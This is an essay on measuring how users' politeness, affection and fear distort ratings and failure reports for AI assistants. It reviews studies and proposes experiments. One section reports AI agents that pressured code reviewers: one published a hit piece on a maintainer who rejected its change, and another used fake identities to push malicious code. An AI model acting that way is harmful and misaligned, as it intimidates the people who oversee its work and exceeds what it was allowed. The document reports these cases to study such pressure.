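Almost half of Dana's successes (384 of 784) come straight after coaxing. She stops as soon as a table is right, so she always credits the latest tone and never finds out that a plain retry would have done as well. Her feedback also misleads the developer. If she rates only the last reply to each task, her votes will show 78% success and leave out 960 of the 1,176 wrong tables. She also has little reason to report the wrong tables, because she blames how she asked.

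*MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study that compared transcripts with participants' own reports, found follow-ups in 61.5% of conversations. Participants reported failure in 30.0% of those conversations, compared with 12.0% of single-exchange conversations, so a follow-up is often a sign of trouble. Yet participants did not report failure in most conversations with follow-ups. One participant sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, while noting that the model "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time".

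Dana's example assumes that the attempts are independent, but real ones often aren't. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), some of the 16 people seeking help with software tried different phrasings and couldn't understand why the replies stayed nearly identical. If an assistant always succeeds on 40% of tasks and always fails on the rest, three tries will still succeed only 40% of the time. Retries can also help for reasons unrelated to tone. "You're doing great, but the third date is wrong" points the model to the error, but the user may credit the praise for the correction.

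### Checking before crediting the tone

The simplest check is to rerun the original prompt in a new conversation. If it succeeds, coaxing wasn't necessary. If it fails, the user has learned little, since Dana's plain request fails 60% of the time. Five reruns are much more informative, because a prompt that works 40% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

If all five fail, the user should run the coaxed prompt five times, also in new conversations. If all five of those succeed, that is good evidence that the coaxed prompt works better on that task, since luck would produce such a complete split less than 1% of the time. To find out whether the tone was responsible, the user also needs to test a version with a neutral addition of about the same length in place of the coaxing, such as "These notes come from a weekly meeting". Whoever grades the replies shouldn't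 know which prompt produced them, because a longer or warmer reply can look better than it is.

An employer deciding whether to recommend encouragement to all staff has to test it on many different tasks, since a result on one task may not carry over to others. If each task gets one randomly chosen tone, the employer needs about 97 tasks per tone for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530 tasks per tone.

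Developers can limit the damage without changing what users believe. In addition to the user's rating of the last reply, they should record whether the first attempt succeeded and how many attempts each task took. For Dana's tasks, these records would show that 40% succeeded on the first attempt and that the average task took almost two attempts.

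## Testing whether users rate an assistant more kindly than they judge it

Recording every attempt won't give Dana's developer an accurate picture if Dana rates each table more kindly than she judges it. She might tell a colleague that a table was mediocre, but give it four stars out of five when the assistant asks how it did. This difference is called politeness bias, and researchers have been trying to measure it since the 1990s.

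People also rate each other more kindly face to face. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, give the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Most would tell him he was doing well, but might be less kind if a newspaper's pollster called that evening. To find out whether people are also kinder to a machine that asks about itself, Nass and his colleagues had a computer ask people to rate its own performance.

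### The classic experiment

The experiment has four steps.

1. The computer tutors the participant. It presents 20 facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and asks how much the participant already knew about each. The experimenter says that the computer uses these answers to choose from 1,000 facts, but everyone gets the same 20.
2. The computer sets a test of 12 multiple-choice questions.
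3. The computer marks the test and praises itself. It tells everyone that they got the same eight questions right, and adds remarks such as "this computer performed extremely well".
4. The participant rates the computer on about 20 adjectives, including "competent", "fair" and "warm". Some participants do this on the same machine, some on an identical machine elsewhere and some on paper.

Since only the last step differs, people who see the computer as just a tool should give it the same ratings in every condition. The self-praise makes the polite answer obvious, but very little else about the computer gives people a reason to be polite. It displays plain text, calls itself "this computer" rather than "I" and never mentions feelings.

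Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, ran this experiment with 30 students, about ten for each way of rating. Students who rated the computer on the machine they had just used gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on another, identical machine gave it 4.5. Ratings on paper were also lower than those given on the same machine. A second study, with another 30 people and a computer that spoke, found the same pattern.

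Ratings given on the same machine also varied less from person to person. The researchers took this as a further sign of politeness, because polite answers tend to be more alike than honest ones.

Reeves and Nass's earlier account describes a version with 22 people, in which those who stayed at the same machine gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives. These 20 results are not independent, because the same few people gave all the ratings. If one group of eleven happened to include some enthusiasts, its ratings would rise on nearly every adjective. Reeves and Nass also found that a voice produced no more politeness than text, though speech from a small 1990s loudspeaker is a poor guide to the voices of today's assistants.

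### Was it politeness?

When the researchers explained their prediction, all the participants said they would never change a rating to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass concluded that the politeness was unconscious. None of the participants had guessed the purpose of the experiment. They all used computers daily, so naive beliefs about machines were an unlikely cause of the politeness.

Perhaps the participants were being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass reply that no participant recalled thinking about the programmer, but this is weak because it trusts what participants said about the programmer after rejecting what they said about politeness. Their better reply is that people who used two machines assumed the same person had programmed both, so politeness towards that person should have raised the ratings of both.

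The walk to the second computer is harder to dismiss as an explanation. It gives people a moment to think and takes them out of the mood of the session, and either could lower a rating even if people were just as polite. Switching to paper also interrupts the session, and it changes the format.

### What ten people per group can show

Researchers often express a difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. With ten people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is at least about 1.3, which would be a very large effect for social psychology.

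The original result was even larger. The test statistic that Heyselaar quotes from it implies a *d* of about 1.6 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 2.6). But the study had only ten people per group, so a difference would be statistically significant only if the observed *d* was at least 0.94. If the real bias were 0.5, the study would detect it less than one time in five, and the estimate would then be nearly twice the real size or more.

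Two independent studies of this size would both detect a bias of 0.5 only about 3% of the time. So either the bias was large in the 1990s, or other studies failed to detect it and were never published.

### The replication with 132 people

Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 both on the same machine and on a separate, identical one (*d* = −0.03). Ratings did not vary less on the same machine either.

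The confidence interval for *d* runs from roughly −0.38 to 0.31. This rules out an effect close to the original in size, at least for these participants and this kind of computer, but a small bias is still possible. Heyselaar chose the sample size to detect a *d* of 0.5, so if the true value were 0.2, a study of this size would fail to detect it about four times in five.

A bias of 0.2 standard deviations could still matter to a developer. Suppose 70% of users would give an answer a thumbs-up if they were frank. If politeness raised everyone's opinion by that amount, about 77% would give it a thumbs-up. A company choosing between two versions of a model might easily act on a seven-point gap.

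Heyselaar's worry that participants thought the two machines shared data deserves more weight than a routine caveat. Both averages resemble the original study's rating on the same machine (5.6) more than its rating on the other one (4.5), as we would expect if people were polite to both computers. But this is only a hint, because students in the Netherlands in 2022 may have liked the tutor more than Stanford students did in the 1990s. Ratings on paper might have settled the matter, but Heyselaar left them out because the change of format could affect the answers.

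The second computer was also in the next room, while Reeves and Nass describe theirs as across the same room. The extra distance should have made it easier for participants to be frank, so it can't explain why the effect disappeared.

### Robots, phones and age

Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, tested the same idea with a humanoid robot, which should give people more reason to be polite than a screen of text. After chatting with the robot for about a minute and a half, 107 students rated it by answering questions from either the robot itself, a different robot or a tablet.

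| Who asked | Likability of the robot (out of 5) | Quality of the conversation (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The same robot | 3.05 | 4.16 |
| A different robot | 2.78 | 4.13 |
| A tablet | 3.09 | 4.36 |

No group's ratings differed significantly from those collected by the same robot. If people were being polite, the ratings given on the tablet should have been the lowest, because a tablet can't be offended, but they were the highest. With about 36 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small bias. People may also have had no criticism to hold back, because the chat covered topics such as pets and favourite colours.

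Asked how much they had thought about the human behind the machine, these participants averaged 3.3 on a five-point scale. Nobody in the 1990s experiments reported thinking about the programmer, so Reeves and Nass's answer to the programmer objection may not hold for today's users.

Researchers in Würzburg tested 108 people with smartphones instead. Participants rated a borrowed phone about equally well whether they answered on that phone or on a second borrowed one, which again suggests no politeness bias. They rated it lower when they answered on their own phones (*d* = 0.57). The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to side with their own phone, but people may also feel freer to criticise on a familiar device.

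Age may explain part of the disagreement. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers as social actors, while older adults still do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Heyselaar's participants were 22.7 years old on average. People in their forties and early fifties are from roughly the same generation as the students of the 1990s, so the original result and the failed replication could both be right.

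That explanation needs testing in a new sample, because a narrow age band such as 43 to 51 can stand out by chance if researchers compare enough groups. A single survey also can't show whether a generation has kept its manners or people learn them as they age.

### When thanking changes the judgement

All of these experiments assume that a user has a settled opinion and reports it more or less honestly, but being polite might change the opinion itself. The experiment in *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* used a chat interface that could suggest replies for the user to send. It suggested a thank-you in one condition, a simple acknowledgment in another and nothing in a third.

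Participants who used the suggested thank-you reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort. They also became more willing to use chatbots often. The chatbot had given the answer they were judging before they thanked it, so the thanks can't have improved the answer.

This may happen because people infer from their own gratitude that the answer deserved it. Or the people who choose to send a thank-you may already have liked the answer, so a fair comparison would have to include everyone who saw the suggestion, whether or not they used it. If expressing gratitude does raise people's opinion of the answer, moving the rating to a separate form won't remove the effect, because they will honestly report that inflated opinion there too. Developers should at least avoid suggesting thanks just before they ask for a rating.

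### A test for current assistants

No published experiment seems to have compared ratings of a current language model given in the chat with ratings of the same model given on a separate form. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey published in October 2026, still bases its discussion of politeness to machines on the 1994 statement of CASA.

Researchers rely on ratings that users' politeness could inflate. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) specified in advance that its AI interviewer would pass one test if people's average ratings of it were above the midpoint of the scale. The interviewer passed for politeness, clarity, impartiality and being motivating. Any bias in its favour would make such a test easier to pass.

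Bias in users' ratings does less harm to a comparison of two assistants if it is the same for both. If users add half a point to each, the difference between the ratings stays the same. If they add more for the assistant they find warmer, the comparison is skewed in its favor. This second case matters most for perceived temperament, so a modern experiment should vary both who asks for the rating and how the assistant behaves.

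There would be six groups. Half the participants would work with a warm persona and half with a neutral one, with the same facts and mistakes in both versions. Each participant would then rate the assistant in one of three ways:

- **In the chat.** The assistant asks how well it did.
- **On a neutral form.** The question appears on a plain page that names nobody.
- **To a named third party.** A university research group, say, asks the question and promises that neither the assistant nor its developer will see individual answers.

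Each participant should give only one rating, because people who have just told the assistant "six out of seven" will probably repeat it to the researchers to stay consistent. The experiment therefore measures the average bias and can't identify which participants were polite.

The neutral form helps locate the cause. If ratings are lower on the form than in the chat, the assistant's own request probably affects them. If they are lower still when a third party asks, users may be softening their answers on the form for the developer's sake, or because they suspect the assistant will see them.

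Suppose the average ratings on a seven-point scale came out like this:

| Who asks | Neutral persona | Warm persona |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| A neutral form | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| A named third party | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The politeness bias is the rating users give in the chat minus the rating they report to an outsider. It is 0.2 for the neutral persona and 0.5 for the warm one. A developer who saw only the chat ratings would think the warm assistant was ahead by 0.7 points, but 0.3 of that is extra politeness. The other 0.4 remains when users report to an outsider, though their frank opinion could still be wrong.

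Most real votes come from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under the reply. The button is in the chat, but the company is asking for the rating, not the assistant. A developer that relies on these votes should add the button to the test as a fourth way of rating, because it can't know in advance whether users will respond to the button more as they would to the assistant or to a form.

### How many people it takes

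A useful rule for comparing two groups is *n* = 16/*d*², where *n* is the number of people in each group. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is rounded up from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the chance of detection.

For a *d* of 0.5, the rule gives 64 people per group, the number Heyselaar aimed for, and for a *d* of 0.2 it gives 400. If individual ratings in the example have a standard deviation of one point, a study would need 64 people per group to detect the bias towards the warm persona and 400 per group to detect the bias towards the neutral one.

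Showing that warmth increases the bias by a given amount takes more people than showing a bias of that size, because it compares four averages instead of two. The rule becomes 32/*d*² people per group. Detecting the extra 0.3 points in the example takes about 356 people in each of the six groups, or some 2,100 in all. With 64 per group, the study would detect the extra bias only about one time in five, and a careless reader might take a failure to detect it as evidence that warmth makes no difference.

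A claim of no bias also needs a large sample. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, a confidence interval of ±0.1 standard deviations would take about 770 people per group. Anyone judging such a claim should look at the interval before the verdict of "no significant difference".

### Faults to watch for

Participants may not believe what the researchers tell them about who will see their ratings. The researchers should ask about this at the end, since a user who thinks the third party passes everything to the assistant has no reason to be franker with the third party. But they should keep the doubters in the main analysis, because there may be more doubters in one group than another, and removing them would undo the random assignment.

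The scale and the buttons must be identical in all groups. Users shouldn't type a rating to the assistant but click one on the form, because typing a low number to someone may feel different from clicking it. The question's wording should change only from "How well did I do?" to "How well did the assistant do?" The warm persona shouldn't add a hopeful remark to the question unless the researchers want to test the effect of such remarks.

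Politeness wears off during a session, so all participants should give their ratings at the same point, after the same short pause. This also keeps the delay equal when some participants have to walk across the room to give their rating.

Missing ratings can raise an average in the same way politeness does. Suppose 60 out of every 100 users would rate an assistant 6 and the other 40 would rate it 3, for an average of 4.8. If half of the dissatisfied users skip the question when the assistant asks it, the average rises to 5.25, although nobody has softened a rating. Both effects mislead the developer, but they need different remedies, so researchers should require an answer or report how many people in each group gave none.

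Users also need something to criticise. If the assistant does excellent work, honest and polite ratings will both be high and no bias can appear. This may have happened with the chatty robot. The assistant's work should therefore contain the same few noticeable flaws in every group. It is harder to decide whether the assistant should praise itself. The original computer did so after every question, and few assistants boast so much today. Leaving out the boasting makes a study more realistic, but if that study finds no bias, it won't show that the original finding was wrong.

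Novelty could inflate the result. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's ratings of a chatbot's likability fell with each conversation. An experiment on people new to the persona may therefore find more bias than exists among people who use an assistant every day. Ideally, participants would use their assigned persona for a few weeks before giving their ratings.

Researchers should also choose one main rating before they start. With 20 adjectives, three ways of rating and two personas, at least one difference will probably look significant by chance.

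None of the experiments so far gave people a reason to fear the machine they were rating, so they don't show whether fear inflates ratings. Researchers could add an easily hurt persona and reuse the no-memory check from the experiment on manners. If users inflate their ratings because they fear a grudge, the ratings should fall once users know the assistant will forget the conversation.

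## Measuring whether users leave failures unreported

Developers can't learn from user ratings about failures that users never mention, even if the ratings are honest. If complaints fall, the assistant may have improved, or users may have become less willing to complain.

For a failure to be reported, the user has to notice it, blame the assistant for it, decide that it is worth reporting and then submit a report. Affection and fear could interfere at any of these stages.

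| What the user has to do | How affection could prevent it | How fear could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | The user trusts a likeable assistant and checks less | It probably wouldn't, since a wary user may check more |
| Blame the assistant | "I must have explained it badly" | The user backs down when the assistant disputes the error |
| Think it worth reporting | "It does so much for me" | The user expects more trouble than benefit |
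| Report it | The user doesn't want to get the assistant into trouble | The user suspects that the assistant will see the complaint |

Small changes at different stages multiply. Suppose an assistant fails 1,000 times in a month. Users notice 60% of the failures, blame the assistant for 70% of those, and report 5% of the ones they blame on it. The 5% covers both deciding that a failure is worth reporting and actually reporting it. The developer then gives the assistant a more likeable manner, and the share of noticed failures blamed on the assistant falls to 50%, while the share of those reported falls to 3%.

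| | Original manner | Well-liked manner |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures that users notice | 600 | 600 |
| Failures they blame on the assistant | 420 | 300 |
| Reports | 21 | 9 |

The assistant now looks more than twice as reliable, although it fails as often as before. A developer who still assumed that 2.1% of failures lead to a report would estimate about 430 failures. These rates are invented, and the real ones are mostly unknown, but there is some evidence about each stage.

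### Who notices

Skilled AI users react openly to failures far more often than unskilled users do. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used a model to grade users' skill in about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025, and used other models to identify failures in the same conversations. They found failures in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users and 24% of those with the least skilled. The most skilled users reacted openly to 59% of the failures in their conversations, and the least skilled to 12%.

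These figures work out to about 38 open failures per 100 conversations for the most skilled users and 3 for the least skilled. A developer who counted complaints would conclude that the assistant failed the most skilled users 13 times as often as the least skilled, when the real ratio was less than three. That ratio doesn't mean that skill causes failure, because skilled users also brought harder tasks.

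This pattern is partly circular, because the model graded users as skilled partly for questioning and refining the answers, which also makes failures visible. The models that looked for failures also used signs such as the user's frustration, so they may have missed some failures that nobody complained about.

How often users complain openly also varies by task. In Potts and Sudhof's study of 100,000 older conversations, open complaints were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can test the answer. When four newer models answered 2,000 of the old prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still "invisible", but that was almost bound to happen because the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers and couldn't react to them.

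### Who gets the blame

No study seems to have recorded whom users blame for each failure, but users could often reasonably be unsure who was at fault. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study of Claude.ai conversations, found *friction* in 49.7% of them, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, from a vague request to an invented fact. The labelling model attributed 38.6% of these cases to the assistant, 19.4% to the user and 42.0% to both, typically because the user left something out and the assistant guessed wrong. When both are at fault, a user who likes the assistant, or who believes that better coaxing would have worked, can sincerely take all the blame.

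In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users actively tried to recover. About half corrected the assistant or supplied what it was missing, and 22.3% rephrased their request. The friction was productive 76.8% of the time when users corrected a factual error, and 81.5% of the time when they challenged the assistant's reasoning. Most of these users were probably not afraid of upsetting the assistant.

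A user who corrects an error in the chat has not reported it to anyone. Someone who writes "the third date should be the 14th" gets a correct table and then has less reason to click thumbs-down. The developer will learn about the error only by analysing the conversation. Users visibly rejected the assistant's output in 1–2% of conversations, whatever the stakes.

We also can't learn much from the 78.7% about failures that users miss, because a wrong date that nobody notices causes no friction. And the study did not capture users who left the chat to start again in a new one.

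### Whether it seems worth reporting

Users often stay silent because reporting takes too much effort. Participants in *Feedback by Design* gave up when the effort of explaining a problem outweighed the likely benefit, and several held back because they had no easy way to say exactly what should change and where.

Gratitude may be another reason. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation. Those who felt AI had made them more capable mostly kept using it after serious errors. Rhonda, who owns a small business, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She told it "I just cannot do this with you right now", made the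 presentation herself and went on using it. She felt AI had helped her escape a religious cult, which mattered more to her than one presentation.

Sal, a medical student, had a different reason for continuing to use a chatbot after it invented a key figure in some investment advice. He laughed off the error because "it isn't supposed to be reliable". Someone who expects errors would report no more of them to the developer than someone who forgives them.

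The study included only daily users, so it left out people who had quit after a bad error. Continuing to use a product also doesn't mean keeping quiet about its faults. Rhonda depends on her chatbot, so she has more reason than most people to want it fixed.

### Attached users who complain

Users who love their chatbot still complain about it. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, analysed 14,081 posts and comments written between 2017 and the start of 2021 on a Reddit forum for users of Replika, a companion app. They treated these as reports of faults, such as scripted replies and lost memories, and found intimate language such as "I love" or "best friend" in 49.9% of them.

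That figure probably overstates how often love and complaint occur together. Vidler and Middleweek sorted the posts by keyword, and one of their categories was intimate language. The words "bug", "error" and "broken" account for only 1,675 mentions in total, so many of the posts may not describe a fault.

The forum posts are still evidence against the simple hypothesis that attachment stops people from complaining. They can't show whether attachment makes people complain less, because nobody knows how many faults these users noticed but never posted about, or what less attached users would have done. Attachment might also change which faults people mention. Someone may protest when a companion forgets their name, because that hurts, but not mention a wrong date.

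### What silence at work suggests about fear

The nearest evidence on fear as a reason for not reporting failures comes from people who keep quiet at work, especially in hospitals. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review that builds on a general model of employee voice, treats the perceived safety and perceived efficacy of speaking up as separate influences. An employee may not report a problem because they expect to suffer for it or because they expect nothing to change.

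People often stay silent about problems even when lives may be at risk. In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, 88.3% of 771 trainees with clinical experience in Colombia, Mexico and Spain had had a concern about patient safety in the previous month, and more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. In *Speaking up about patient safety concerns*, a survey of 118 nursing students, most had noticed safety concerns, errors or broken rules, but the majority said they had not spoken up. Fear of a negative reaction was one of the main barriers, and more advanced students were less likely to speak up than beginners.

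The other person's status and manner affect whether people speak up. Murphy's *To err is human. To speak up?* describes a study in which trainee doctors were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior physician than by a nurse or a peer. The 18 trainee surgeons interviewed for *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016) felt torn between their supervisor's authority and their duty to the patient, and a supervisor's approachability affected whether they voiced a concern. Airlines face the same problem and train crew members to question a superior's plan. The surgeons mostly raised their concerns as questions. In a chat, a user who asks "Are you sure about the third date?" may likewise be reporting an error as directly as they feel able to.

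Fear of superiors doesn't explain all of this silence. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* covers two simulation studies of training in speaking up, one of which found an improvement and the other no significant change. In both, participants were less likely to speak up to a circulating nurse, whom they were unlikely to fear as a superior. They may not have appreciated the nurse's role. Users may likewise not bother to argue with an assistant they see as a mere tool.

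The hospital research gives good reason to expect that many people who notice an AI failure will say nothing, and that an approachable manner can help them speak up. But it is a poor guide to how many would stay silent out of fear of the assistant. A senior surgeon can damage a trainee's career, while most assistants have no such power over users, who can close the window and complain to someone else. The situations are more alike if an employer uses the assistant to monitor staff, or if the assistant can send emails and publish posts.

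Confidential reporting channels may matter more than the assistant's manner. In *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, 36% of trainee anaesthetists agreed that their leaders encouraged them to report incidents, but almost 99% thought a confidential reporting system was important for safety.

### Agents that put pressure on reviewers

People who judge an AI agent's work now have some reason for fear. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes rejecting a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then researched him online and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Willison (12 February 2026) also reports that the agent responded to the rejection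 with a link to its post.

The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, denied ordering the attack and shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file included the instruction "Don't stand down". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Reviewers have much the same reason to fear becoming the next target in all three cases, though the odds matter for judging the agent.

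The UK AI Security Institute found another case in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent the institute was testing used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Shambaugh calls the attack on him "ineffectual", though he thinks it would work on the right person. Both maintainers stood firm, but two cases can't show how reviewers usually respond. A reviewer who approved the code to avoid a fight would be much less likely to write about it than one who refused.

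No published study seems to have measured whether attacks like these, or an assistant's perceived temperament more generally, change the share of failures that people report.

### Planting errors

To measure that share, a researcher needs to know about every failure, including those that nobody mentioned:

reporting rate = failures that users reported ÷ all failures

Seeded errors are the easiest way to get the denominator, and medical researchers already use something similar. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *U Can't Touch This*, had a doctor deliberately break minor hygiene rules during simulated operations to see whether the anaesthesia team would speak up. Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, also varied the senior person's manner. They randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a surgeon who either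 encouraged or discouraged them, in order to test whether this affected their willingness to speak up about a surgical mistake. With an assistant in place of the surgeon, the experiment could run like this:

1. The researcher plants the same error in the output of every persona, such as one wrong date in a table of deadlines. A small trial beforehand helps to find errors that some people notice and others miss.
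2. Each participant works with one randomly chosen persona. All participants get the same instructions on how to report a fault.
3. The researcher collects the finished table as well as any reports. A participant who corrected the date and reported nothing must have noticed the error and kept quiet about it.
4. Afterwards, the researcher shows participants several entries, some of them correct, and asks which ones they had thought were wrong while they were working. People who "remember" errors in correct entries reveal how far such answers can be trusted.
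5. The researcher asks what caused the error and why the participant did or didn't report it, then explains that it was deliberate.

Recording the stages separately greatly reduces the number of participants the experiment needs. In the invented example, the overall reporting rates are 2.1% and 0.9%, and a researcher would need about 1,600 participants per persona, with one error each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But 42% of participants would notice the error and blame the original assistant, compared with 30% for the well-liked one, and detecting that difference would take only about 250 participants per persona.

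Both percentages are shares of all participants, not just those who noticed the error. If a warm persona makes careless people even less likely to notice, those who do notice will not be comparable between the two groups.

### Auditing real sessions

People in an experiment know that someone is watching, and a planted wrong date is simpler than many real failures, such as answering a slightly different question from the one the user asked. A developer therefore also needs to audit a random sample of all real sessions. If it audits only sessions that led to a complaint, it will find only failures that somebody reported.

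The auditor should check the assistant's output against the user's request and any source documents, without seeing the user's rating or later reactions. Otherwise, an angry reply will alert the auditor to an error they would have missed if the user had stayed silent, and the measured reporting rate will be too high.

A model can do the first pass, but agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Potts and Sudhof report that two models reading whole transcripts agreed 86% of the time on whether a conversation had failed and how visibly. The models agreed 94% of the time when they worked from the same list of warning signs, which models had already extracted, but both would miss any failure that left no trace in that list.

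People should therefore check some of the sessions the model passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a model audits 1,000 sessions and flags 100, and people confirm a failure in 80 of those. They also check 100 of the 900 sessions it passed and find failures in two. This suggests 18 failures among the 900, for a total of 98. If users reported two of the 98, the reporting rate is about 2%.

The estimate is rough, because two failures in 100 sessions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The sessions that the model passed could therefore contain anywhere from 2 to 63 failures. Checking more of them would narrow that range.

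### Comparing personas in real use

To test whether temperament affects reporting, the developer can randomly give users a warm or a plain version of the same assistant for several weeks and audit both the same way. It should compare reporting rates rather than numbers of reports, because people may use an assistant more if they like it, which gives it more chances to fail. It should also check how many users leave each version. If the people most likely to complain stop using the plain assistant, its reporting rate will fall even if fear and affection have no effect on reporting.

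Researchers need to count votes, corrections in the chat and complaints to a support team separately, because users of the warm version might click thumbs-down less often but correct the assistant just as often.

Two further tests could distinguish concerns about safety from doubts about efficacy. The developer could tell one random group of users, truthfully, that only a human team sees their reports, and show another group examples of faults that the team fixed because of earlier reports. If users are afraid of the assistant, the promise of privacy should increase reporting, especially for a persona that seems touchy or vindictive. If they think reporting is pointless, the examples should increase it more than the promise does.

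## Measuring what users hold back from an assistant

Users can also keep things from the assistant itself. Someone who asks for help answering a warning letter from their boss may not mention that they had been drinking at work, and will then get advice that doesn't fit their situation. People often tell a machine more than they would tell a person, because they don't expect it to judge them. But they may tell it less if they think it judges them or could remember what they say, report them, or end the conversation.

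### Why people confide in machines

The best-known evidence that people open up to machines comes from a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asks about sleep, mood and other aspects of mental health. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) told some participants that a program ran the interviewer and others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a person controlled the interviewer in some sessions and a program did in the rest.

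Only participants' beliefs affected their fear of being judged. Those who thought they were dealing with a program scored an average of 16.5 on a scale of this fear, compared with 18.6 for the others. They also did less to present themselves in a good light. The paper gives the effect on fear as *d* = 0.75, but the averages and test statistic reported with it imply about 0.39, close to the 0.37 given for self-presentation. The team dropped 94 of its 239 recruits, including those who didn't believe what the experimenter had told them about who was in control, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their beliefs.

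These scores measure how people felt, not how much they revealed. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* describes a journal article in which the same team reported that people also disclosed more openly when they thought only a computer was listening.

Both groups met the same friendly character, so the experiment shows the effect of thinking a person is watching. It doesn't show that people think machines can't judge them. A chatbot user who suspects that company staff read the chats is in much the same position as the participants who thought someone was watching.

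Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, compared the virtual interviewer with written forms. They asked 24 members of the Colorado National Guard, back from a year in Afghanistan, about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form (which goes on their military record), 0.33 on an anonymous form and 0.79 to the interviewer. In a second study, 126 soldiers and veterans reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on an anonymous form and 1.21 to the interviewer, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.08).

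The interviewer nodded and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that", so its sympathetic manner may have led people to disclose more than they did on the form. But participants always filled in the anonymous form before the interview, which gave them time to remember more, and they could mention symptoms in a spoken answer that they couldn't report by ticking yes or no. Comparing the interviewer with a cold version of itself would have been a better test of its manner.

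### When a face or voice brings caution back

People also make less effort to please a machine. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) gave 40 students a mock job interview using the same distorted voice recordings, and told half that the interviewer was human. Those students smiled during 13% of the questions and filled silences during 47%, compared with 8% and 28% for students who thought it was a computer (*d* of roughly 0.7 and 0.9). The two groups' stated impressions of the interviewer did not differ reliably, but the study was too small to draw firm conclusions about them.

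If people relax because nobody seems to be there, a human-like face should make them more careful again. Two older laboratory studies found that it did. Kang and Morie (2013) cite work by Krämer and colleagues in which people chose between an educational documentary and an entertaining programme. They were more likely to give the respectable answer when an animated character asked than when the question came by text or voice alone. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, in *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, cite a study in which people presented themselves more favourably to a talking face than to text.

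Both papers then failed to find the effect in larger samples. Tourangeau and colleagues put either a researcher's photograph or a plain logo in a web survey that 3,047 people completed. Out of seven possible embarrassing admissions, such as using cocaine or not voting, people made an average of 3.27 with the logo, 3.21 with a man's picture and 3.31 with a woman's. The margins of error rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 admissions for either picture. Using respondents' names and remarking on their earlier answers made no difference either. Kang and Morie found no overall difference between a text questionnaire and a human-like character among 294 people online.

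The effect may depend on a moving, expressive face, since one survey used still photographs and the other a character without facial expressions. Time may matter too. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people described themselves more and more flatteringly to a virtual human over repeated meetings, while people using a text system became more frank. If that holds for today's assistants, a one-hour experiment could miss caution that grows over months of using an assistant with a voice or an avatar.

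A chatty manner can also make people say more without making them more honest. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper on AI voice interviewers, cites work by Rhim and colleagues in which more conversational chatbots led people to disclose more about themselves but also to give slightly more socially desirable answers. Researchers who count only words or personal details would mistake this for a gain in candour.

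### Interviews by language models

Studies with language models have the same problem. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a person or a small language model about times they had needed help with their studies. Students wrote about 65% more to the model, mainly because it asked more than twice as many questions. Answers were about equally specific in both groups, although the study could have missed a difference of up to 0.75 points on a five-point scale.

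Only students interviewed by the model used the skip button, 22 times in all. Refusing to answer a person may feel rude, so people might give a person a vague answer but refuse a machine outright. The students may also have been tired of questions. An open refusal is better for oversight than a vague answer because researchers can count refusals.

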